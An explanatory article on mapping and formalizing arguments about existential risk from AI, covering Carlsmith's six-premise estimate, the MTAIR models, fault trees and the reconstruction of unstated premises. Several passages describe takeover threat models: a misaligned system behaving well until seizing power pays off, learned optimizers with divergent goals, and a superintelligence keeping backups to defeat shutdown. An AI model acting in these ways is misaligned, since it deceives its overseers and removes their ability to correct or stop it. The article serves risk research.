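# Argument mapping and autoformalization of AI risk reasoning

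## Arguments about AI risk and the forms they can be written in

Argument mapping means drawing an argument as a graph, in which the nodes are claims and the links show which claims support or attack others. Autoformalization means automatically translating natural language into a formal language that a program can check. Researchers who study catastrophic risk from AI have adopted both because most of the case for that risk exists only as prose. Some build causal models of the debate by hand, as the Modelling Transformative AI Risk (MTAIR) project did, and others use language models to do this. Some also hope that such checks could be used to judge AI-written conceptual alignment research, which is work on making AI safe that neither experiment nor proof can settle.

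### Premises, conclusions and validity

An argument offers some statements, its premises, as grounds for another statement, its conclusion. For example, if every shop on Mill Street closes on Sundays, and the bakery is on Mill Street, then the bakery closes on Sundays. This argument is valid because anyone who grants the two premises has to grant the conclusion. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Validity and Soundness* defines an argument as valid if no argument of its form could have true premises and a false conclusion. A sound argument is a valid one whose premises are all true. If the chemist on Mill Street opens on Sundays, the first premise is false and the argument is valid but not sound, though the bakery may still close on Sundays.

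Swapping two of the statements makes the argument invalid: every shop on Mill Street closes on Sundays; the bakery closes on Sundays; so the bakery is on Mill Street. We can show this by describing a bakery on another street that also closes on Sundays. Logicians call a situation in which the premises are true and the conclusion is false a countermodel. The situation need not be real, so a program can search for countermodels without knowing anything about shops. Finding out whether the first argument is sound, however, requires someone to check the actual shops on Mill Street.

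Stanford University's *Validity and Invalidity, Soundness and Unsoundness* separates deductive arguments, whose premises are supposed to guarantee the conclusion, from inductive ones, whose premises give it only some support. Arguments about AI risk tend to mix the two, with steps laid out like a deduction and a probability attached to each step.

### Carlsmith's argument about power-seeking AI

The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith made the best-known argument of this mixed kind in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), while working at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy. He asks how likely AI systems are to cause an existential catastrophe, one that destroys humanity's long-term potential, by 2070. He focuses on what he calls APS (advanced, planning, strategically aware) systems. These outperform the best humans at some tasks that confer real power, such as science,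 strategy or persuasion. They also make and carry out plans based on models of the world, and those models represent the effects of gaining and keeping power with reasonable accuracy.

The argument has six premises, and Carlsmith gives each a credence, a degree of belief between 0 and 1, assuming all the earlier premises are true. The short labels below come from David Thorstad's *What power seeking theorems do not show*. The last column is the running product of the credences.

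| Premise (all by 2070) | Credence | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Possibility: APS systems become feasible to build, technically and financially | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| 2. Incentives: there are strong incentives to build and deploy them | 0.80 | 0.52 |
| 3. Alignment Difficulty: APS systems that would not seek power in unintended ways once deployed are much harder to build than ones that would, yet still look attractive to deploy | 0.40 | 0.208 |
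| 4. Power-Seeking: some deployed APS systems do seek power in this way, with damage of, say, more than $1 trillion in total | 0.65 | 0.135 |
| 5. Disempowerment: the power-seeking grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 0.40 | 0.054 |
| 6. Catastrophe: that loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 0.95 | 0.051 |

The result is about 5%. The argument is meant to show that a chain of events with this probability would end in the loss of humanity's future, which Carlsmith calls "a disturbingly substantive risk". Carlsmith does not say that the argument is sound, and two of the six premises have credences below one half.

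The two credences of 0.40 lower the total most. For Alignment Difficulty, Carlsmith is unsure how hard it will be to remove power-seeking from a system in the circumstances it will face, and how often a flawed system would still look good enough to deploy after developers have tested it and considered liability. Disempowerment gets 0.40 because the fifth premise requires far more harm than the fourth. The fourth requires a trillion dollars of damage, about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, and a world that has suffered that much may well react in time. Carlsmith explains the other numbers more briefly. The credence for Possibility comes from forecasts that the report does not discuss, and Carlsmith invites readers to substitute their own. Carlsmith also admits to having thought little about Catastrophe.

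All of these figures are uncertain. When Carlsmith puts low and high estimates into the premises, the overall probability ranges from about 1% to about 40%, and the central estimate varies between 1% and 10% with mood and with which considerations are salient. The format may also bias the result, since people hesitate to give any premise a very high probability and the total therefore tends to fall as premises are added. As a partial test, Carlsmith restates the argument with three premises, at 0.65, 0.35 and 0.20, which multiply to about 0.046. The shorter version drops the requirement of strong incentives, so it covers every scenario that the six premises cover and some others, and its probability should strictly be no lower. It is lower by half a percentage point, which Carlsmith would count as noise.

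In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note to the report that raises the estimate to more than 10%. The note gives no new credences for the premises, so it is unclear which of them changed. If the whole increase came from one of the six premises, it would have to be one of the two with a credence of 0.40, rising to about 0.78, because raising any other single premise to certainty leaves the product below 8%. In the 2025 post *Leaving Open Philanthropy, Going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith puts the probability that the technology destroys the future of the human species in the "double-digit" range, without mentioning 2070.

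### Why the conclusion is hard to check

The catastrophe has not happened, and if it does, there may be nobody able to score the forecast. If 2070 arrives without one, that will be very little evidence for a 5% forecast over a 10% forecast, because the two gave that outcome probabilities of 0.95 and 0.90.

Experiments can provide evidence about parts of the argument. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI via Misaligned Power-Seeking* (2023) breaks the case into separate claims, one of which is that some AI systems will know that they are AI systems and whether they are in training or in deployment. Researchers can test a model for this knowledge, and they can also put a model in an artificial setting to see whether it tries to gain power. A positive result in the second test is relevant to the fourth premise but not the fifth, because it is no evidence about whether people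 would manage to contain such a system in the world. The sixth premise is largely a question of value, which no experiment will answer. An appendix to the review matches its claims to Carlsmith's premises but describes the two sets as closely related, not identical. Even when researchers can test a claim, somebody still has to argue from that evidence to the corresponding premise.

Carlsmith does not think the premises are worded precisely enough for a prediction market, and two people who assign different credences to a premise may be interpreting it differently.

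Readers can still check whether the argument's steps connect, whether its numbers are consistent, and whether objections to it have answers. A program can do some of this checking, but only if somebody first writes the argument in a form it can read. There are four main forms, and the fifth premise, Disempowerment, is written differently in each.

### Argument maps

An argument map lets a program list which claims lack support and which objections lack a reply. Argdown is a plain-text syntax for writing such maps. Titles of claims stand in square brackets and titles of arguments in angle brackets, a plus sign marks support, a minus sign marks attack, and the indentation shows what each line supports or attacks. With considerations from Carlsmith's report, the fifth premise could look like this:

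```
[Disempowerment]: Power-seeking AI will permanently disempower nearly all of humanity.
  + <Waiting>: A misaligned system can behave well until seizing power is worth the risk.
  - <Correction>: Serious incidents will bring recalls, new laws and treaties.
    - <Cost of caution>: Developers who pay for safety fall behind those who do not.
```

The software draws the graph from this kind of text. Several arguments can share one claim by referring to its title. The worked example on the Argdown site is a debate about censorship. In it, the claim that violent films cause violent behaviour appears once, with one argument supporting it and another attacking it.

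Whoever draws the map must also decide what an objection is aimed at. In Argdown's *elements of an argument map*, green arrows stand for support, red ones for attack and purple ones for undercuts, which are objections to the step from premises to conclusion. The arrow from "Cost of caution" should be red if the objection is that laws and treaties won't come at all, and purple if it is that they will come but won't be enough. Carlsmith's prose can leave this choice open. The map has no place for the 0.40, though, and no program can tell from it whether any of the four claims is true.

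### Bayesian networks

A Bayesian network lets a program compute the probability of the conclusion and find numbers that contradict each other. *Automating the Modelling of Transformative Artificial Intelligence Risks*, a thesis on turning texts about AI risk into such networks, explains the form in its chapter *Context and Theoretical Foundations*. The network is a graph without cycles. Its nodes are uncertain variables, and each node has a table of probabilities for every combination of values of its parents, the nodes with arrows into it. The probability of any complete state of affairs is then a product with one factor per node:

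P(X₁, …, Xₙ) = P(X₁ | parents of X₁) × … × P(Xₙ | parents of Xₙ)

In the chapter's textbook example, wet grass has two parents, rain and a sprinkler, so its table has four rows. The grass is wet with probability 0.99 if it rains and the sprinkler runs, and with probability 0.01 if neither happens.

Written this way, disempowerment is a node whose parents are the first four premises. Each parent is either true or false, so the node's probability table has sixteen rows. Carlsmith fills in only the row where all four premises are true, with 0.40. Multiplying the six credences amounts to putting zero in the other fifteen. Carlsmith calls the result a lower bound because disempowerment could also happen when one of the premises is false. For instance, somebody might build a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity, with no strong incentive to do so. Carlsmith would add a percentage point or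 two for cases like this, which the network would represent as nonzero entries in the other rows.

The thesis *Automating the Modelling of Transformative Artificial Intelligence Risks* contains a fragment of Carlsmith's argument in network form, which a language model helped to extract. The fragment gives disempowerment a probability of 0.208, and catastrophe a probability of 0.95 if disempowerment occurs and zero if it does not. These figures imply a probability of about 0.198 for catastrophe, but the fragment gives 0.05. The error is in the figure for disempowerment, which is the product of Carlsmith's first three credences when it should be the product of the first five, 0.054. A program could catch the inconsistency by multiplying the probabilities, without assessing any claims about AI. The chapter on foundations also lists the wrong credences for Carlsmith's premises (0.95 for the second,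 for example), but finding that error requires checking the original report.

### Logical formulas

Formulas let a program check whether the conclusion follows from the premises, and produce a countermodel if it does not. The usual language is first-order logic, which has names, predicates, "all", "some" and connectives such as "and" and "if". Whoever writes the formula first has to choose a signature, the list of names and predicates it will use. With "humanity" as a name and four predicates, the fifth premise becomes:

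∃x (APS(x) ∧ Deployed(x) ∧ SeeksPower(x)) → Disempowered(humanity)

The fifth premise means that if some APS system is deployed and seeks power, then humanity is disempowered. The fourth premise is the part before the arrow, asserted on its own. The sixth is that if humanity is disempowered, a catastrophe occurs. A program can prove from these three formulas that a catastrophe occurs. Without the fifth, it can produce a countermodel in which a deployed APS system seeks power, but humanity keeps control and no catastrophe occurs.

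The proof never uses the first three premises. Carlsmith includes them to make the fourth credible, and a formalizer who wants the proof to use them has to rewrite the fourth as a conditional: if the first three premises hold, then some deployed systems will seek power. Both versions are valid, but a critic who rejects Alignment Difficulty is rejecting a premise that only the second version needs. Neither version keeps the 0.40, the trillion-dollar threshold or the year 2070.

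### Networks of arguments and objections

In the fourth form, each node is a whole argument and each arrow is an attack, and a program can work out which arguments survive the objections. For example, the argument for the fifth premise infers disempowerment from large-scale power-seeking. The argument from correction attacks it on the ground that people will recall products, pass laws and regain control after serious incidents. The argument from competition, that careful developers lose out to careless ones, attacks the argument from correction. Under a common rule, the program accepts an argument if accepted arguments defeat all its attackers. Nothing attacks the argument from competition, so the program accepts it, rejects the argument from correction, and accepts the argument for disempowerment.

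Adding a node can change the verdict. Carlsmith's point about cost holds only where strong coordination is missing, so a critic could object that governments will make every developer bear the same cost. If that objection goes unanswered, the argument about the cost of caution is defeated, the argument about correction stands, and the argument for disempowerment is defeated. The main attraction of the form is that a new objection can overturn a conclusion, as happens all the time in prose debates about AI risk, whereas no extra premise can make a valid proof invalid. Its weakness, in this simple version, is that an argument is either in or out, so the form cannot represent a credence of 0.40.

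## Causal models of the AI risk debate built by hand

Carlsmith's six premises describe one route to catastrophe. Other researchers expect a different route or reject one of his assumptions, so a map of the whole debate has to include their views too. Ben Cottier and Rohin Shah drew such a map in 2019, and the MTAIR project then set out to turn it into a model that could take probabilities as inputs.

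### The Cottier and Shah diagram

Cottier and Shah's *Clarifying some key hypotheses in AI alignment* (2019) presents a diagram of boxes joined by arrows, in which many of the boxes hold a yes-or-no question. Arrows marked "Yes", "No" or "Defer" lead from a question to the hypotheses, failure scenarios or research approaches that the answer makes more plausible. One question is whether the first artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system at least as good as any human at almost all economically relevant cognitive tasks, will behave like a single agent pursuing goals. Someone who answers yes has more reason to want something close to a proof of safety, while someone who answers no may expect a collection of specialised AI services instead and may be content to correct mistakes along the way.

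The arrows stand for evidence and looser relations, not logical implication, so a program could not check the diagram for validity. Cottier and Shah also left out premises that they thought AI safety researchers already agreed on. One reader noted that the diagram also omits deliberate misuse of AI and the question of whether AI researchers will be cautious by default. Another asked why an arrow ran from agent-like AI to humans being outcompeted economically. A few months after the diagram came out, its maker replied that they could not be certain of the original reason and offered a new one. In the same reply, the maker rejected a suggested arrow because the link was too weak for the diagram's "clutter budget".

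### What the MTAIR team built

The Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory funded MTAIR for its first year, and Daniel Eth, David Manheim and Aryeh Englander led it. Different members wrote different parts of the model, working from a literature review, their own understanding of the debate and comments from outside researchers. They published the map in eight forum posts. *Modeling Transformative AI Risk (MTAIR)* (David Manheim, 2021) introduced it as a preliminary version. A summary report, *Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project*, followed in 2022.

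The team used Analytica, a commercial program for decision models. Most nodes are variables, each standing for a hypothesis or a quantity. Others are modules, which open to show a smaller network inside, and small square nodes combine their inputs with AND, OR or NOT. Like a Bayesian network, the graph has no cycles. An arrow from A to B means that information about A changes the probability of B, whether or not A causes B. For example, an arrow runs from the date when advanced AI arrives to the number of breakthroughs still needed to build it. An early date would suggest that few breakthroughs remained, but wouldn't cause this. The team therefore says the model is not strictly causal.

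The first module deals with analogies. Its main question is how hard it will be to improve AI further once it reaches what the team calls high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), the ability to do almost all the economically relevant information-processing that people do, or to learn it quickly. The evidence comes from human evolution, human culture, the brain, the history of AI and current machine learning. The team combines it with a naive Bayes classifier, which in the simplest case multiplies the prior odds by one ratio for each piece of evidence E:

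P(easy | E₁, …, Eₙ) / P(hard | E₁, …, Eₙ) = P(easy) / P(hard) × P(E₁ | easy) / P(E₁ | hard) × … × P(Eₙ | easy) / P(Eₙ | hard)

The classifier separates two questions that people often treat as one. Neuroscientists can investigate whether the human neocortex has a uniform architecture, and the likelihood ratio represents how much the answer matters for AI. If a uniform neocortex is equally likely whether improvement is easy or hard, the ratio is 1 and the finding doesn't change the estimate of how easy improvement is. The classifier also treats the pieces of evidence as independent once we know whether improvement is easy, which is doubtful for facts about the brain and facts about the evolution that produced it.

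A second group of modules estimates when HLMI will arrive and by which route. The routes include extending current deep learning, simulating evolution and emulating a human brain. Each needs enough hardware and the right software, and HLMI arrives when the first route succeeds. The team estimates how much computing power a project could buy by dividing the project's possible budget by the price of computing. They note that taking the earliest of several uncertain dates tends to make the forecast too early, while taking the date of the last requirement on each route tends to make it too late. They do not know which bias is larger.

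The next modules cover the pace of progress after that, and then learned optimization, the worry that training may produce a system that searches for ways to reach some goal. *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019) gives the example of a neural network that runs a planning algorithm, predicting the outcomes of different plans and looking for one with the desired outcome. Such a system's goal may differ from the one it was trained for. Cottier and Shah compare this to natural selection, which optimized for reproduction and produced humans who also pursue pleasure at the expense of reproduction. Cottier wrote the MTAIR module on the subject, in *Modeling Risks From Learned Optimization*.

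The last modules cover safety research and failure. Developers might align HLMI before deploying it or correct its behaviour as they go. If neither works, the map has two main bad outcomes. In one, a single system or a coalition gains a decisive advantage over the rest of the world and causes an existential catastrophe. In the other, people gradually lose control, which can happen without anyone seizing such an advantage.

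### From the neocortex to a takeover

One path through the map runs like this:

```
The neocortex is uniform
  → AI is easy to improve around HLMI
  → few breakthroughs remain
  → capabilities jump suddenly
  → one project leads
  → one system or coalition can gain a decisive advantage
```

The first claim, that the brain runs one simple algorithm, is in dispute. Brain regions can take over each other's work, which supports the claim. For example, hearing regions in ferrets can process signals from the eyes after surgeons reroute the nerves. But each function is found in the same place in different people's brains, which counts against it. If the claim is true, other simple algorithms may also scale up to high intelligence. Improvement around HLMI would then be more likely to be easy, and fewer separate breakthroughs would be likely to remain.

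Martin and Eth's *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities* (2021) supplies the middle of the path. They assume that the remaining breakthroughs are of roughly equal size. If only a few are left, the last one covers a large part of the distance, and capabilities jump when somebody makes it. If the last thing missing is hardware rather than software, the jump depends on how much weaker a system with slightly too little computing power would be. Some project will reach the jump first, so HLMI will probably start out in one place. If that HLMI is misaligned, it could gain a decisive advantage and cause a catastrophe.

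Each arrow only shifts a probability, and other nodes can shift it in the opposite direction. For example, AI systems might trade code and knowledge easily, which would help other projects catch up. The weakest part of the model may be the number of breakthroughs. Martin and Eth provisionally count up to two new paradigms and nine smaller breakthroughs as "few", but they had not decided what counts as a fundamental breakthrough.

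They also use the modules on pace to compare the public positions of the AI alignment researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, the economist Robin Hanson, and an unnamed sceptic. An intelligence explosion here means that AI speeds up AI research until progress becomes almost vertical. A jump is a sudden gain that does not depend on this feedback.

| | Yudkowsky | Christiano | Hanson | Sceptic |
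|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence explosion? | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Jump around HLMI? | Yes | No | No | No |
| Growth of the world economy after HLMI | Ever faster, with no significant doublings on the way | Ever faster, after doublings of about a year | Doubles in weeks to months | Doubles in years or longer |
| HLMI spread over many systems? | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Yudkowsky and Christiano both expect an explosion. Their disagreement is about the jump, so further argument about whether an explosion will happen would not settle it. The path above is one way to argue about the jump.

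### Why the expert estimates stayed a plan

The team finished the qualitative map and a first software version that could accept probabilities. It planned to ask experts for the probabilities and then run a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeatedly draws a value for every uncertain input and records how often each outcome occurs. Manheim's *Elicitation for Modeling Transformative AI Risks* explains why this had to wait. Experts disagree about what HLMI means, and some reject the concept, so an average of their forecasts might combine answers to different questions. Also, people who are not already worried about learned optimizers may not know the term well enough to answer questions about them, and leaving those people out biases the result.

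The team therefore began with a task in which people sort cards with AI terms on them into groups and explain their choices. It tried the task internally but had not yet used it with outside experts, and had no clear way to summarise the results except through long discussion. Manheim leaves open who counts as an expert, since generalist forecasters may give better probabilities than AI researchers. The map could turn out to be more valuable than any numbers put into it, according to the post.

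The map's graph has no cycles, so it cannot represent a feedback loop in which AI speeds up economic growth and that growth pays for more AI. Some nodes are also ambiguous. For example, a reader asked whether the claim that machine learning "exhibits easy marginal intelligence improvements" referred to today's algorithms or to the ones that will produce HLMI. Someone who expects a single great breakthrough in the future would reject the claim for today's algorithms but accept it for the later ones.

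### Carlsmith's argument with outside views added

In 2023, members of the project built a smaller Analytica model around Carlsmith's six premises. Users set a probability for each premise with a slider, and the model multiplies the probabilities. Users can also load estimates from the reviewers Open Philanthropy asked to assess Carlsmith's report. The reviewers' median estimate was 9.15%, though a few gave no figure because they were reluctant to accept how Carlsmith divided up the question.

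The model treats Carlsmith's argument as an inside view, which breaks the question into steps. Users can weigh it against outside views, which compare it with similar arguments and predictions, such as earlier predictions of extinction and the record of futurists in general. If a user gives the inside view three times the weight of the outside views, an inside estimate of 5% and an outside estimate of 1% average 4%. The diagram also shows the considerations behind the outside views, but their arrows don't represent calculations, so the user reads the considerations and picks a number.

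The reviewers disagreed so much that the team also fitted a probability distribution to their answers on each premise. Multiplying draws from these distributions gave a risk below 1% half the time and above 15% a tenth of the time. Similarly, as the uncertainty around each of Carlsmith's own numbers grows, the median of their product falls from 5% to about 0.75%.

It would be a mistake to conclude that the risk is lower. Suppose an argument has two premises, each with a probability of 0.5, so that the product is 0.25. Now suppose we are unsure of both figures, and each is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.9. The four possible products are 0.01, 0.09, 0.09 and 0.81. Their median is 0.09, but their mean is still 0.25, and the mean is what matters for a decision. In the team's model, too, the mean hardly moves. In general,

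E[xy] = E[x] E[y] + cov(x, y)

so the mean stays put only if the covariance is zero. The team assumes this and concedes that it is probably false. If people who are too optimistic about one premise tend to be too optimistic about the others, the covariance is positive and the mean risk is higher than the model shows.

Participants at a workshop with fellows of PIBBSS, an AI safety research programme, also discussed the model. They thought that a trillion dollars of damage was an odd halfway stage for a quiet takeover through manipulation or legal business. They also found Alignment Difficulty hard to use. Even if it is true and somebody builds a misaligned system, other developers may have aligned systems that can help with defence, so an estimate for the next premise has to average over very different scenarios. Several participants wanted to split the premise into the chance that somebody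 builds a misaligned system and the difficulty of building an aligned one. The group also suggested raising the weight of the outside views from its default to match that of the inside view. It noted that a model of power-seeking systems leaves out catastrophes caused by rapid change, with no system seeking power.

### Barrett and Baum's fault tree

Engineers who assess nuclear plants often use fault trees, which start from an accident and work back through AND and OR gates to the events that could produce it. Barrett and Baum (2016), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, applied the method to an AI that improves itself until it far exceeds human intelligence and takes control. Their catastrophe requires all six of these conditions:

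- Superintelligence through self-improvement is possible.
- People build the "seed" AI that starts the process.
- Containment fails.
- Human attempts to make the AI's goals safe fail.
- The AI does not make its own goals safe.
- Nothing deters the AI from acting unsafely.

An AND gate joins the six conditions, so preventing any one of them is enough to prevent the catastrophe. Barrett and Baum add interventions to the tree, such as review boards for risky research and AIs that police other AIs, and show which conditions each could affect. They give no probabilities, because estimating them rigorously would take much more research.

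The tree covers far less of the debate than MTAIR does. It models one kind of scenario and leaves out gradual loss of control without a superintelligence. It also defines catastrophe differently from Carlsmith. Barrett and Baum assume, for the purposes of the paper, that losing control of the future is not in itself a catastrophe, so deterrence can still prevent one after the AI has gained its advantage. Carlsmith's sixth premise is that permanent disempowerment is almost certainly catastrophic. The two models could therefore classify the same future differently, and their outputs would not be comparable even if Barrett and Baum had supplied numbers.

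### Structure and numbers

An entrant in Open Philanthropy's AI Worldviews contest argued that people who model AI risk spend too much effort on the numbers and too little on the structure. The entrant compared Carlsmith's argument to a hurdles race with one runner, where the only question is whether the runner finishes, and pointed out that a solution to alignment or an unrelated catastrophe might finish first. The entrant built a model with all three runners, took probabilities and dates from a survey of people interested in AI risk, and simulated the race thousands of times. The estimated risk was 6.7%, compared with 9.8% in a model that used the same probability for each step but ignored timing.

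That is a large change, but it depends on strong assumptions. In the model, alignment is a single discovery that removes the risk completely. Respondents' median dates were also close, between 2054 and 2057 for catastrophe and 2060 for solving alignment. Anyone whose probability for Alignment Difficulty already allows for a solution arriving in time would also count that solution twice.

Another forum essay makes the case for structure with a toy example. AGI is feasible with probability 0.3, and if it is feasible, people build it with probability 0.8, which gives 24%. The writer then adds a second parent node, the incentive to build AGI, which is present with probability 0.6. If AGI is feasible, people build it with probability 0.9 when the incentive is present and 0.05 when it is absent. The result is now

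0.3 × (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.05) = 0.168

or about 17%. The extra node did not cause this drop by itself. The new numbers imply that people build a feasible AGI with probability 0.56, where the old figure was 0.8. Anybody who gave consistent answers would get the same total from both networks. Adding the node can still be useful, because it may lead people to notice that their first answer was too high. The race is different, since adding the other runners changes which event the model is about.

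### Risk models in 2026

The thesis *Automating the Modelling of Transformative Artificial Intelligence Risks* directly continues MTAIR, using language models for part of the work. Other recent modelling focuses more on estimating the harm AI systems could do than on mapping a debate, partly because regulators have begun to ask for such estimates. For example, the code of practice under the European Union's AI Act calls for "state of the art" risk modelling without defining it.

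*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) draws on a workshop with 22 experts to list unsettled questions. It compares two proposals. In one, modellers write out scenarios that lead from a hazard to a harm and estimate the risk of each. In the other, modellers use a Bayesian network to set thresholds for intolerable risk. The paper concentrates on cyberattacks, on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and on some kinds of loss of control. It finds no consensus on best practice. It also lists getting well-calibrated estimates from experts as a remaining difficulty for Bayesian networks, five years after MTAIR postponed collecting such estimates for its own model.

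Some people also doubt that splitting the question into parts improves the answer. In an online discussion of cyber-risk estimates, one critic guessed that experts would give better estimates if modellers asked them directly about the outcome of interest, especially when the experts know more about an AI system than its benchmark scores.

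## Reconstructing an argument and finding its unstated premises

Carlsmith numbered his own premises, but most people who argue about AI risk do not, so someone has to identify their premises before anyone can map or formalize the argument. Reconstructing an argument means rewriting the prose as numbered premises and a conclusion. This is hard mainly because speakers usually leave something out. Logicians call an argument with at least one unstated premise an enthymeme.

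### The procedure

An analyst can proceed like this:

1. Find the conclusion and write it as a full sentence.
2. List the premises that the author states.
3. Look for a countermodel to the argument so far. If there is none, stop.
4. Add the weakest plausible premise that rules out the countermodel, and return to step 3.

In 2016, when asked about AI wiping out humanity, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt replied by asking whether people wouldn't notice and turn the computers off. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) quotes his answer as one version of a popular argument that humanity will have chances to intervene. The conclusion is that AI will not cause human extinction. Schmidt's premises are that people would notice if an AI began to wipe them out and that they would then try to turn it off.

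One countermodel is that people notice too late. To rule it out, we add that they would notice in time. In another, they act in time but the AI has already copied itself to machines elsewhere, so we also add that an attempt made in time would work. Now the conclusion follows. Swoboda and colleagues object that a superintelligent system would foresee the attempt and keep backups in many places. That is an objection to the last premise, which Schmidt never stated. (Schmidt has since called AI an existential risk, mainly because of misuse.)

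Another way to show that an argument is invalid is to build a parallel one with true premises and a false conclusion. Hitchcock (1985), in *Enthymematic Arguments*, gives the example of someone who argues that nuclear weapons have prevented a war between the superpowers, because there has been none since both sides got them. A parallel argument is that new cars have prevented a fight between two neighbours, because the neighbours haven't fought since they both bought one. Failing to think of a parallel proves little, since the analyst may just lack imagination. Programs can search more thoroughly, and philosophers have found hidden premises with the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL.

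### Why validity is cheap

Any argument becomes valid if we add the premise "if the premises are true, the conclusion is true", which Hitchcock calls the argument's associated conditional. He gives the absurd example that two plus two equals four, so Ulan Bator is the capital of Mongolia. Here the added premise is true in standard logic, where "if A, then B" is false only when A is true and B is false. But we can show that it is true only by showing that Ulan Bator is the capital, so the argument gives nobody a reason to believe its conclusion.

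Step 4 makes the problem worse. Suppose the stated premises P and an added premise B together imply the conclusion C. Then B alone implies the associated conditional, "if P, then C". Since this is true of every premise that could fill the gap, the associated conditional is the weakest of them and at least as probable as any other. A program instructed only to add the weakest plausible premise would therefore add it every time. In Schmidt's case, it would add "if people would notice and try to turn the AI off, then AI will not cause human extinction", which hides both assumptions that the countermodels exposed.

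The added premise therefore has to be informative, meaning that a reader can assess it without already having decided whether the conclusion is true. Hitchcock proposes generalising the associated conditional over the terms that the premises and the conclusion share. Suppose someone argues that Samantha is trustworthy because she has red hair. Samantha appears in both the premise and the conclusion, so the general version is that anyone with red hair is trustworthy, which is plainly false.

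*The Case of the Missing Premise* says this recipe is appealing because it is mechanical. In its example, someone infers guilt from a confession, and the recipe supplies the premise that anyone who confesses to a crime is guilty. But some people confess falsely, and the arguer may have meant only that confessions are usually true. The associated conditional is too weak to be useful, and the full generalisation may be more than the arguer would accept. Choosing a premise in between requires judging what the arguer is committed to.

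Asking the person who made an argument may not reveal its missing premise. Hitchcock once reasoned that a house would be easy to find because it was just off the main road, and was not aware of having left out a premise. Miller (2019) notes that most invalid arguments can be made valid by adding any of a great many statements that cannot be the missing premise.

### Charity

Analysts often choose among the candidates by the principle of charity. Jacquette (1996) takes this to mean giving an argument every benefit of the doubt and reconstructing it as the most compelling valid inference its author might have intended. According to Jacquette, the principle is justified only if people who leave premises out are usually able to give good arguments and intend to do so. This factual assumption may not hold for every remark in a press interview.

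Charity can also lead the analyst to write a different argument. A charitable reader of Schmidt could change the conclusion to "extinction is unlikely" and the added premise to "people would probably notice in time". The new argument is easier to defend, but Schmidt may not have meant it. *A New Approach to Charity* points out that textbooks tell analysts to be both charitable and faithful to what the arguer said, but give little advice on what to do when the two conflict.

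According to *The Problem of Missing Premises*, people who add unstated premises generously and unstated conclusions sparingly will find few fallacies in ordinary argument, while people who do the opposite will find many. A count of the fallacies in writing about AI risk would therefore depend partly on how generously the analyst added premises.

### The Argument from Human Frailty

Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct three arguments against focusing on existential risk. Such arguments are common in newspapers and interviews but rare in academic journals, where a 2022 paper by Müller and Cannon is one of the few exceptions. The Argument from Human Frailty draws on remarks like that of Noel Sharkey, a computer scientist, who put the danger down to "the natural stupidity of believing the hype". "Frailty" covers ignorance, carelessness, selfishness and malice, as well as the failings of organisations.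 In shortened form, the reconstruction is:

1. AI poses an existential risk only in combination with human frailty.
2. If so, we can reduce the existential risk from AI by reducing the relevant frailties.
3. So we can reduce the existential risk from AI by reducing the relevant frailties. (From 1 and 2)
4. We have reasons to reduce those frailties that have nothing to do with existential risk from AI.
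5. If 3 and 4 are true, there is little need to devote significant resources to scenarios involving superintelligence or an AI takeover.
6. So there is little need to devote significant resources to such scenarios. (From 3, 4 and 5)

The argument is valid, but its last step is valid only because premise 5 is its associated conditional, the claim that if the step's other premises are true, so is its conclusion. Premise 5 connects Sharkey's remark about where the danger comes from to a conclusion about how to spend money, and Swoboda and colleagues say this premise is open to debate. A parallel argument shows the difficulty, since a town still needs a fire brigade even though careful cooking reduces house fires and we have other reasons to cook carefully.

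Swoboda and colleagues also suggest that finding out which frailties matter may require research on takeover scenarios. If so, premise 4 would support the work that the conclusion treats as unnecessary. A defender of the argument could reply that there isn't enough money for both, but would have to show this.

A different problem with premise 1 is that several research groups might each act responsibly and still produce results that are dangerous in combination. A defender can answer that failing to coordinate is also a human frailty. But if every decision that contributes to a disaster counts as frailty, premise 1 is true of any technology and therefore uninformative about AI. Broadening the definition of frailty also weakens premise 4, because our reasons for correcting familiar failings may not apply to everything it would then include.

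Premise 2 is also open to doubt, because people may be unable to overcome their frailties well enough to make much difference. Swoboda and colleagues point out that leading AI researchers such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun disagree so widely about the risk that some of the best-informed people must be badly wrong.

All this counts against the reconstruction, but not necessarily against Sharkey. Swoboda and colleagues say that accuracy about individual authors was not their main concern, and they do not attribute the premises to anyone they quote. A critic could use the same remarks to argue only that familiar failings deserve more money than takeover scenarios do. That argument would need a weaker premise than premise 5, and the fire brigade example would not count against it.

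### AI survival stories

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2026), in *AI Survival Stories*, reduce the case for existential risk to two premises:

1. AI systems will become extremely powerful.
2. If AI systems become extremely powerful, they will destroy humanity.

The conclusion that AI systems will destroy humanity follows without any further premise. "Extremely powerful" means able to threaten humanity's survival. "Destroy" covers extinction, a drastic fall in population lasting thousands of years, and the loss of people's ability to make meaningful choices. The argument concerns the next few thousand years.

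Because the argument is valid, anyone who expects humanity to survive has to reject a premise. Cappelen and colleagues describe four main ways to do so, which they call survival stories, and raise difficulties for each.

| Survival story | Premise rejected | Why humanity survives | One difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical Plateau | 1 | The science is too hard | AI may speed up AI research |
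| Cultural Plateau | 1 | Humanity bans the research | Each developer gains by carrying on |
| Alignment | 2 | AI's goals give it no reason to destroy us | AI and people may compete for resources and control |
| Oversight | 2 | We detect and disable dangerous systems | Small risks add up over thousands of years |

The table shows that sceptics, who often call stories of AI catastrophe speculative, rely on a prediction of their own that may be just as speculative. It also shows a conflict over policy. People who rely on oversight want to prevent every accident, whereas people who rely on a ban may need an accident to persuade governments. Cappelen and colleagues imagine that in 2030 a safety measure stops an AI from destroying a small city. Because nothing terrible happens, nobody bans further research, and in 2040 a stronger system destroys humanity. They recommend using accidents to press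 for a ban, and later made clear that they do not support causing them.

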